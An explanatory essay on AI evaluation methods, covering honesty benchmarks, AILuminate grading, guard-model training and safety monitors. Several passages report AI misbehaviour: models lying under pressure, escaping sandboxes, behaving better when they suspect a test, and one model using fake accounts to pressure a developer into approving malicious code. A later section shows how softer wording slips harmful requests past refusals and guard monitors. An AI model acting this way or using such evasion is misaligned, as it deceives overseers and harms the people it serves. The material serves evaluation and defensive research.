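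### A high rank and a high guessing rate

Current rankings can also conceal a weakness. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra also came second for accuracy on a broad test of factual knowledge, but on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave guessing rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The settings differed (Astra ran at maximum effort, Carbon at high effort), but the gap is very large.

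A model's accuracy and guessing rate can vary independently, so a more accurate model can give more false answers. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving false answers to 23.6% of all questions (0.59 × 40%). Another answers only 50% correctly but guesses on 11% of the rest, so it gives false answers to 5.5%, less than a quarter as many.

According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the index in use since October has four equal parts: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Avoiding guesses counts for only 5% of the index. If the score for avoiding guesses is 100% minus the guessing rate, Carbon's 48-point advantage over Astra is worth 2.4 points in the index. Astra would cancel that with a 16-point lead on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with a weight of 15%.

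Those weights may suit a company that wants a coding agent and checks its work automatically, but they are a poor fit for a reference service, whose users can't easily spot a false answer. The firm publishes the guessing rate separately, so such a service can ignore the overall rank.

A ranking also depends on which tests it includes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a tie between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The research group Epoch AI's own index put Astra ahead by 166 to 164. But Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), so a buyer could reasonably choose either model.

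### Separating honesty from accuracy

A score for "truthfulness" often mixes lies with honest mistakes. TrustGen's score, for example, covers hallucination, sycophancy and honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately.

Each test case concerns a factual claim and has three steps:

1. The testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. They record what it states about the claim.
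2. In separate conversations without that pressure, they ask the model about the same claim to find out what it believes.
3. They compare the statement with the belief to judge honesty, and the belief with the facts to judge accuracy.

A model lies when its statement contradicts its belief, even if the belief is wrong and the statement happens to be true. A model that repeats a mistaken belief is honest but inaccurate. A reply that avoids committing to an answer counts as evasive.

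A single truthfulness score can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from lying. Suppose two models each score 70 because they give true answers to 70 of 100 questions under pressure. One believes the truth about 70 of the questions and always reports its beliefs. The other believes the truth about 95 but lies about 25 of those. The first model needs better knowledge, while the second misreports what it already knows.

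Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. On a combined measure, better knowledge could therefore look like greater honesty. Their method assumes that the model's answers to neutral questions reveal what it believes. If the model also lies when nothing seems to be at stake, or changes its answer with the wording, the comparison fails.

### How AILuminate calculates a grade

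AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, gives an AI system one overall grade from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the procedure:

1. Testers send the system 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories. The categories include violent crimes, hate, privacy, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for example).
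2. A group of AI models, some of them guard models, judges whether each reply violates the benchmark's rules.
3. The system's score S is the percentage of its replies that are violations. The overall score pools all 12,000 replies.
4. The testers divide S by the score of a reference system to get the ratio S\*. The reference comes from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes whichever of their two scores is worse.
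5. The ratio determines the grade, except that Excellent requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S ≤ 0.1% |
| Very Good | S\* ≤ 0.5 |
| Good | 0.5 < S\* < 1.5 |
| Fair | 1.5 ≤ S\* < 3 |
| Poor | S\* ≥ 3 |

The same calculation gives a grade for each category, using that category's own reference score. The cutoffs appear in each system's results, such as those for GPT-4o mini in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*. For indiscriminate weapons, the reference system's violation rate is 24.4%. A system earns Good in this category with a rate between 12.2% and 36.6%, so more than a third of its replies can be violations. In MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, which covers Llama 3.1 405B, Good extends to about 45%.

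These rates probably overstate the danger, because Ghosh and colleagues designed the judging models to miss as few violations as possible, so the models flag many acceptable replies. The reference scores contain the same bias, which partly cancels out in the ratio. Still, a Good grade means only that a system is about as safe as a small open model, and a reader could easily take it to mean more.

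A system can also fail in a severe category and receive a good overall grade. Suppose it gives violating replies to 80% of the weapons prompts, which earns a Poor in that category, and to 5% of the prompts in each of the other eleven. Its overall violation rate is

(800 + 11 × 50) / 12,000 = 11.25%

The twelve reference rates in the English version average 18.7%. The overall reference score uses one model's results throughout, while each category uses the worse of two, so the overall score must be between half of 18.7% and 18.7%. For any reference score in that range, a violation rate of 11.25% gets an overall grade of Good. The other eleven categories would all be graded Very Good.

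When every category has the same number of prompts, each counts equally toward the overall score, so helping with a nerve agent weighs as much as breaching copyright. With 12 categories, complete failure in one adds only 8.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

The category grades also have a weakness, because the benchmark assigns each violation to the category of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads the system to explain how to commit fraud, the violation counts as defamation. A category grade may therefore miss some of the violations it seems to cover.

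The grade also leaves out some properties entirely. According to MLCommons, this version excludes bias because testing for it requires longer or repeated interactions. A system that treated women and men very differently could get the same grade as one that treated them alike.

### When one result makes another less informative

The formulas above assume that each score means the same thing regardless of the other scores. That assumption fails if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

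Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did well in a test of whether it would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

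But Mythos 5.2 was also more suspicious of being tested than other recent Claude models. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, researchers examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version and found that it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

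A simple formula shows why this matters. Let p be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test. Let a be its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects one, and b its rate when it doesn't. The rate that the testers observe is

r = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In the most worrying case, the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Its misbehaviour rate when it doesn't suspect one is then r / (1 − p), where r is the observed rate and p is the share of tests it suspects. With r = 3.1%, that rate would be 5.4% if p = 43% and 78% if p = 96%. These aren't estimates for Mythos 5.2, because the figures for r and p come from different tests and a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. They show that a low observed rate is weaker evidence against frequent misbehaviour when the model often suspects a test.

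An average of the two results would be misleading, because suspicion makes good behaviour weaker evidence about real use, rather than adding a fixed amount of danger that good behaviour can offset. Testers would have to estimate a and b separately, perhaps by changing how realistic the scenarios look. Cheema argues that Anthropic said little about the size or even the direction of the effect.

During an earlier AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The incident led them to disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Either could explain the low rates of misbehaviour.

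### Why testers still publish overall scores

Ghosh and colleagues defend AILuminate's single grade because people without technical training have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system or allow its use. If AILuminate published only the separate scores, each buyer would still have to weigh them, privately and perhaps inconsistently, and a developer could advertise whichever score looked best. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and object to them.

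Averaging also reduces random error. If four scores have independent standard errors of 3 points, their mean has a standard error of 3 / √4 = 1.5 points. The same effect applies to AILuminate, which has 1,000 prompts in each category and 12,000 in total. If the true violation rate is 20%, chance variation in the prompts gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for one category but only 0.4 points for the full set. The worst score, by contrast, is especially sensitive to noise because an unlucky result on any test can determine it.

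Adding prompts doesn't correct errors that all the tests share. Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the judging models the largest source of error in AILuminate, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. A precise average is also of little use if it combines results the buyer would rather see separately.

The usual remedy is to publish the component scores with the overall score, as AILuminate does with its category grades. MLCommons has gone further by grading resistance to jailbreaks separately from ordinary safety. In a draft release covering 39 systems, it gave three Very Good for safety but none better than Good for resistance to jailbreaks. No system did better under attack than without it. If MLCommons had pooled the two sets of replies, a strong result on ordinary prompts could have offset weak resistance to jailbreaks in the overall score.

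Publishing category grades helps only if people use them. A buyer can set minimum grades for the most dangerous categories, then use the overall score to choose among the systems that meet them. Requiring at least Fair in every category would exclude the system in the example above that failed on weapons, despite its overall grade of Good. Testers can help by reporting the number of test cases and the margin of error for each category, and by checking whether modest changes to the weights alter the ranking.

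## What happens when one classifier is trained on many kinds of harm

Joint training is harder to undo than an average of separate scores, because training on every category of harm changes the same parameters. A classifier may do worse on one category because its parameters are also trained on the others, which researchers call task interference. But it can also do badly on a category that has few examples, unreliable labels or a vague definition, and most published results on guard models don't separate these causes.

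### The joint loss

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's outputs are. With K categories, the usual joint loss is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ)

Here θ stands for the shared parameters, L₁ is the average loss on the first category, and w₁ is that category's weight. At each step, training computes the gradient of L, the direction in which L rises fastest, and moves θ a small distance the opposite way. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, each update is a weighted sum of the updates that each category's loss would produce alone.

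Each category of harm has a weight in training, even if the developer never chooses one. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) show in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that a category's share of the training examples acts as its weight. If 90% of the harmful examples are harassment and 10% are about weapons, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

Many guard models have a separate yes-or-no output for each category, and there the imbalance is between positive and negative examples. Nearly every text in the training data is a negative example for self-harm, so a classifier can make the self-harm loss quite small by almost always answering no. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, corrected for this by multiplying the loss on each category's positive examples by

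√(number of negatives / number of positives), up to a maximum of 12.

The training data had only about 1,300 examples of self-harm, so each was given roughly eight times its normal weight. When one of the smallest networks was trained without this weighting, F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20, and recall across all kinds of harmful prompts fell from 49% to 26%. The false positive rate improved from 17% to 9%, but only because the network flagged fewer prompts overall. This was a single run, though the effect is far too large to be chance.

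Missing labels cause a different problem. If a dataset gives each text only one category, a fraud request labelled "illegal activity" becomes a negative example for fraud, and training lowers the fraud score on a text that should score high. Only 13 of the 25,997 harmful prompts in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' main training set had two labels. Categories overlap much more often than that. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled texts from nine safety datasets and found that 35% of the harmful ones belonged to several categories.

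*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-category classifier whose training avoids most of these false negatives. A safe text counts as a negative example for every category. A harmful text counts as a negative for at most one category, chosen from those unrelated to its label, and the loss ignores the other unlabelled categories. No category receives more of these harmful-text negatives than it has positive examples, so they can't outnumber the positives in a rare category.

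With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris Content Guard caught more harmful replies than the best of seven other models in all 14 categories. On requests, it led in 11 categories and trailed on chemical weapons (61.1% against 65.6%), cyber offence and illegal activities. The comparisons are between whole systems, so they can't isolate the effect of the loss. But one jointly trained classifier can evidently do well on many kinds of harm.

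### When updates conflict

Suppose a classifier has only two parameters. The harassment loss falls fastest if they change in the direction (2, 1), and the weapons loss falls fastest in the direction (−2, 1). Raising the second parameter reduces both losses, but the first should go up for harassment and down for weapons. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative, and in this example it is −0.6.

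With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined update is

0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (−2, 1) = (1.6, 1.0)

For a small step, a category's loss falls by about the step size times the dot product of the update with that category's own best direction. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

| Weights (harassment / weapons) | Update | Change in harassment loss | Change in weapons loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | (1.6, 1.0) | −0.42 | +0.22 |
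| 0.5 / 0.5 | (0, 1.0) | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0 / 1 | (−2.0, 1.0) | +0.30 | −0.50 |

In the top row, the classifier gets worse on weapons, but the weighted total still falls by 0.36, so a developer who watched only that number would see progress. With equal weights, both categories improve, even though their gradients conflict exactly as much.

Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to do damage only when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply upwards. With sharp curvature, a step helps the category with the larger gradient less, and harms the other more, than one would predict from the gradients.

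Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the part of each category's update that works against the other. If g₁ and g₂ are the weighted updates and they conflict, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this changes the combined update to (0.64, 1.60). The harassment loss then falls by 0.29 and the weapons loss by 0.03, so both improve. But a plain weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives an update in exactly the same direction. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad always amounts to changing the weights from step to step.

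### Adding categories one after another

New kinds of misuse appear after a guard model is finished, and the response that takes the least work is to train it further on examples of the new kind alone. This gives the old categories a weight of zero, as in the bottom row of the table, where training on weapons examples raises the harassment loss. Over many steps, the parameters can drift far from values that worked for the old categories, as *Anchor-Aided Multi-User Semantic Communication with Adaptive Decoders* (2026) explains. The resulting loss of accuracy on those categories is called catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen first reported in 1989.

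*Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (2025) shows the pattern in a misinformation detector trained on one news event after another. The detector's accuracy on an event usually peaked just after it trained on that event and then gradually declined. The paper's remedy reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

To test forgetting in guard models, Mo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on five domains in turn: agent safety, physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. The models, including the largest, became worse at naming the category of harm. Performance declined less with the paper's alternative, which trains a separate small model for each domain and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But this method also has a component that selects which of the small models to use, and Mo and colleagues retrained that component on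 a 20% sample from all the domains. Some of the advantage may come from this repeated exposure to earlier domains.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) groups the remedies for forgetting into three families. Developers can penalise changes to parameters that matter for the old categories, replay some old examples alongside the new ones, or add new parameters for the new category. Replay lets the old categories influence training to some extent again. Penalties that are too strict prevent the model from learning much that is new.

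Retraining on all the data together avoids the problem altogether. It takes more computation, and the developer then has to check every category again.

### Nineteen guard models in eight domains

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how guard models' performance varies between kinds of harm. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies, and extracted over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. The policies cover eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They then used language models to write both texts that break a rule and harmless texts on the same topic, and tested 19 guard models on the resulting dataset of more than 100,000 examples.

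About half the examples are harmless, so a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than many published scores.

Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on 23 categories from Instagram's policy. Instagram belongs to Meta, which also makes Llama Guard, so the policy should suit these models. Average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first generation to 0.605 in the fourth. The gains were largest in categories that the first version had hardly covered:

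| Category | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.045 | 0.692 |
| Platform abuse | 0.151 | 0.440 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.472 | 0.797 |

The score for detecting hate speech, by contrast, fell from 0.777 in Llama Guard 3 to 0.734 in Llama Guard 4, and progress on harassment and child exploitation was small or inconsistent. Kang and colleagues warn that a model series can get worse at detecting common risks as it expands to new ones.

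Interference would explain this, but so would the changes Meta made to the training data and the underlying language model between generations. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, for example, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. A four-point fall in one category could also be chance.

Outside social media, Llama Guard 4 often did worse than Llama Guard 2. The table compares both with the best of the 19 models on some of the tests.

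| Test | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 0.497 | 0.621 | LLM Guard, 0.768 |
| EU data protection law | 0.644 | 0.060 | MDJudge 2, 0.817 |
| Human resources (service firms) | 0.525 | 0.363 | Granite Guardian 5B, 0.846 |
| Law | 0.622 | 0.566 | Granite Guardian 3B, 0.802 |
| Education | 0.447 | 0.335 | Granite Guardian 3B, 0.800 |
| Code generation | 0.510 | 0.390 | Granite Guardian 5B, 0.640 |
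| Cybersecurity | 0.880 | 0.835 | MDJudge 2, 0.891 |

Llama Guard 2 had the higher F1 on every test outside social media, but this did not always mean it was better at telling violations from other texts. In law it caught 87% of the violations, but its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 49%, no better than flagging texts at random. In code generation it was better on both measures, with recall of 36% against the other model's 29% and precision of about 87% against 60%.

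Between them, four models took first place in all the tests. IBM's Granite Guardian models did best in formal settings such as finance and law, while LLM Guard, which runs on GPT-4o, led on social media. Kang and colleagues suggest the differences come from each developer's training data. If so, better data could improve results in the weak domains without splitting the model.

They also argue that larger guard models aren't always better. Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters had a higher average F1 than the version with 8 billion (0.485 against 0.423), but its recall and precision were both near 50% in every domain, which is what random guessing would achieve. The comparison between Granite Guardian 3B and 5B (0.774 against 0.749) is better evidence, though those two models differ little in size.

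Nearly all the models did much better on some categories than on others. On Instagram's policy, average F1 across the guard models was 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across social media, precision averaged 0.701 and recall 0.479, so the models missed more than half of the violations. Kang and colleagues describe this as a preference for missing violations over raising false alarms. Even so, on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a monitor with that precision and recall would flag about a fifth of the harmless ones. Most models did better with the context of a whole conversation than on single messages.

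The models ranked differently on accuracy and robustness. Kang and colleagues took violations that five leading models had all caught, altered them to evade detection, and measured how many each model then missed. The F1 column below gives each model's average on the twelve unaltered test sets.

| Guard model | Average F1 | Missed after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.75 | 92.8% |
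| MDJudge 2 | 0.74 | 77.6% |
| WildGuard | 0.72 | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard | 0.71 | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.71 | 67.7% |

Granite Guardian 5B has the highest F1 but the worst robustness, while WildGuard scores less than three points lower on F1 and keeps about 80% of its detections. A buyer who looked only at F1 would choose the model that is easiest to evade. WildGuard may be more robust partly because it flags anything suspicious more readily, which would fit its high false positive rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

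None of these results isolates interference. Isolating it would require comparing a model trained on every kind of harm with an identical model trained on only one, with the same examples of that harm used to train both.

### The same weak categories at every size

Results from da Cruz Filho and colleagues don't fit the prediction that a larger model should be less affected if categories compete for limited capacity. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts in seven categories, then trained much smaller models to reproduce the labels, a method called distillation. They tested all the models on 1,176 harmful prompts with labels from another source. The table gives F1 for each category.

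| Category | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | DistilBERT (66 million) | MiniLM (22 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
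| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Illicit acts | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |

All four models are weakest on the bottom three categories, although the largest model has more than 300 times as many parameters as the smallest. Self-harm was the rarest category in the training data, yet every model did much better on it than on illicit acts. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the ranking, at least once the loss has been reweighted.

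da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category definitions, above all that of harmful advice. Their category covers bad medical, legal and financial advice, but also advice that leads to some other harm. Models tended to label these prompts as safe, because the advice looks innocent by itself, or as illicit acts, because they recognised the act behind it. The proposed solution is to keep only specialised advice in this category and to move advice on committing a crime to the category for that crime.

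This is plausible for harmful advice, but agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small models learned from Llama Guard's labels and would repeat its mistakes whatever the cause. da Cruz Filho and colleagues also didn't check how well the test labels, which they converted from other classification schemes, match human judgement. There was also little training data for sensitive information. Retraining the same models with the revised definitions would be a much better test.

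### Evidence that joint training can help

Research on multi-task learning, which trains one network for several tasks at once, suggests that interference may not be inevitable. A network trained on related tasks can learn features that are useful for all of them. Most of the experiments involve images, translation or robot control, so the results may not apply to guard models. But many compare the shared network with separately trained ones, a comparison that Poly-Guard lacks.

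Methods like PCGrad are meant to reduce interference by adjusting the gradients or weights during training. Kurin and colleagues compared several of them with simply adding up the losses, and gave every method a fair chance to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones). No method consistently beat the plain sum. In one test, which resembles the task of a guard model with many categories, the network had to assign 40 yes-or-no labels to photographs of faces. PCGrad was no more accurate than the plain sum on this test and took about 35 times as long to train.

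Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results formed a trade-off curve, on which better French meant worse Chinese. All the special methods they tested produced results on this curve, so a developer could have obtained the same results by choosing fixed weights for the two languages. Larger models improved the whole curve.

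Romanian made up about 1.5% of the French and Romanian data. The best results on new text came from fixed weights that gave Romanian many times that share. The special methods weighted the two languages nearly equally and did worse. A rare category may therefore need more weight than its share of the data, but not necessarily as much as a common category.

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, compared jointly trained image models with models of the same size trained on one dataset. Joint training tended to help more as the models grew, and for some pairs of datasets it went from harmful to helpful. But the amount of conflict between gradients hardly changed with model size or the choice of loss weights. Counting gradient conflicts is therefore a poor way to tell whether training on two categories together makes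 a classifier worse at detecting them.

Later work has moved towards choosing the weights well. *AutoScale* (2025) uses measurements such as the relative size of the gradients to guide the weights of a plain sum. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that methods for removing conflicts can reduce accuracy. On simple image tasks, its joint training method did better than training a separate network for each task.

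Some sets of categories may still not belong in one model. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), Standley, Zamir and colleagues trained networks on every combination of five image tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. With a small network, learning all five together gave a 19% higher loss than using five separate networks of the same size, but the separate networks needed five times the computation. When Standley and colleagues shrank the separate networks to match the joint network's total computation, the joint network was 0.3% better, and networks that learned three or four tasks were 4% to 5% better than separate ones.

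The effects of one task on another were hard to predict. Learning to estimate surface orientation improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but the orientation estimates usually got worse. Pairs of tasks that worked well together in a small network didn't reliably do so in a large one (r = 0.08), and similar tasks didn't necessarily work well together. So a developer can't assume that two kinds of harm should be trained together because they seem similar.

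A few networks, each trained on a well-chosen group of tasks, usually worked best. In the small-network experiments, this arrangement beat five separate networks while using half the computation. Finding good groups takes many training runs, but Standley and colleagues could predict the results for larger groups fairly well from pairs of tasks. For a guard model with seven categories, that would mean training a network on each of the 21 pairs.

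## When a harm detector responds to wording, dialect or pretence

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, and that can be something that only tends to accompany harm. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose 90% of the harmful messages in a dataset contain a violent or crude word, and only 5% of the harmless ones do. A detector that looks only for those words has a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 5% and an AUROC of 0.925, but it misses every politely worded threat and flags every harmless message that contains one of those words.

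A harm detector that relies on a shortcut such as wording isn't robust, because attackers can get through by avoiding the cue. It is also biased, because people who use the same words innocently set off more false alarms. Moving the threshold reduces missed attacks only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse.

### Explicit wording

A monitor adds nothing when it flags a request the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measures recall on the harmful requests that a model would answer.

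Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Two language models checked that the versions were requests for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a version as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

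344 requests were refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and in 297 of the 344 cases both rated at least one answer harmful. This suggests that in most cases the softer version was not simply a milder request.

Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were guard models and two were probes on Gemma's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Each monitor used a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. The table gives results for the indirect versions in every column but the last. The last column counts how many of the 344 requests each monitor missed in a version that the model answered.

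| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, requests the model refused | Recall, requests the model answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

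All seven detectors did worse on the requests that mattered, which were the ones the model answered. The attention probe caught only 22% of these, despite an AUROC of 0.92. On the direct versions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of all requests but only 35% of the 71 that the model answered.

The answered requests could also be milder, which would make them harder to flag whatever their wording. Karne checked this by sorting the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, recall pooled over the four guard models was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. Severity can also vary within a category, so comparing different wordings of the full set of 647 requests gives better evidence. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges requests against a written policy, flagged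 59% and 76%.

The size of the gap depends on which model the monitor protects. With Qwen3-32B in place of Gemma, gpt-oss-safeguard caught indirect requests about equally often whether Qwen refused or answered them. But Qwen answered more of them than Gemma did, and gpt-oss-safeguard, still the best of the guard models, missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

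Karne also tested the cause directly by steering Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text unchanged. Shifting them from indirect towards blunt wording, by the average difference between the two, raised the share of answered requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The share still rose to 96% when Karne calculated the difference from harmless prompts alone, so the guard was responding to bluntness itself. This was one intervention on one guard model, and Karne treats it as consistent with the other results rather than as proof.

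Combining monitors helped very little because they tended to miss the same requests. With false alarms held to 1% in total, flagging a request when either of two monitors flagged it was never better than using gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together missed 184 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153.

Looking inside the model for a signal of harm separate from its decision to refuse doesn't seem to help either. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of reading harm from the activations of 15 open models. The readings independent of that decision caught no more reworded harmful requests than the model's own refusals did at the same false positive rate. The readings that caught more were closely tied to the decision, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

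### What it costs to train the wording cue away

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the rest, resetting the threshold each time to give a 1% false positive rate. The "alarming word" column covers harmless questions from XSTest, such as how to kill a computer process. The last column is average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Recall, indirect requests the model answered | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming word | Recall, other tests |
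|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as originally worded | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

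Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it had learned a new shortcut, treating indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of those false alarms but lowered recall by nine points.

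False alarms on harmless questions that contain alarming words were harder to remove. Even the best version flagged 4.8% of these questions, twelve times the original rate. To reduce these false alarms, Karne tried adding 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. When they were added to the harmful requests as originally worded, the guard's recall on the answered requests fell to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts tend to mention sensitive subjects indirectly, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

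In each case, a style of wording appeared under only one label in the training data, and the guard learned to associate the style with that label. A developer can avoid this by including examples of each style under both labels, but only for styles they think of in advance.

A separate robustness score would reveal the wording problem if testers reported recall at each level of explicitness, especially on answered requests. Splitting the monitor by kind of harm probably wouldn't fix the problem, because the gap appeared in all eight of Karne's categories and a weapons detector trained on bluntly worded requests can learn the same shortcut as a general one.

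### Dialect and mentions of identity

The best-known case of a misleading cue comes from hate-speech detection. Sap and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that tweets with features of African American English were labelled toxic more often than other tweets in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the association and, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive.

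Part of the problem was the labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), examined how labels vary with annotators' attitudes, partly by having 641 people rate the same 15 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on these people's labels learns to make both errors, at the expense of the same group.

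Names of groups can become false cues too. If a dataset mentions gay people mostly in abusive messages, a classifier may treat the word "gay" as evidence of abuse, as Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018.

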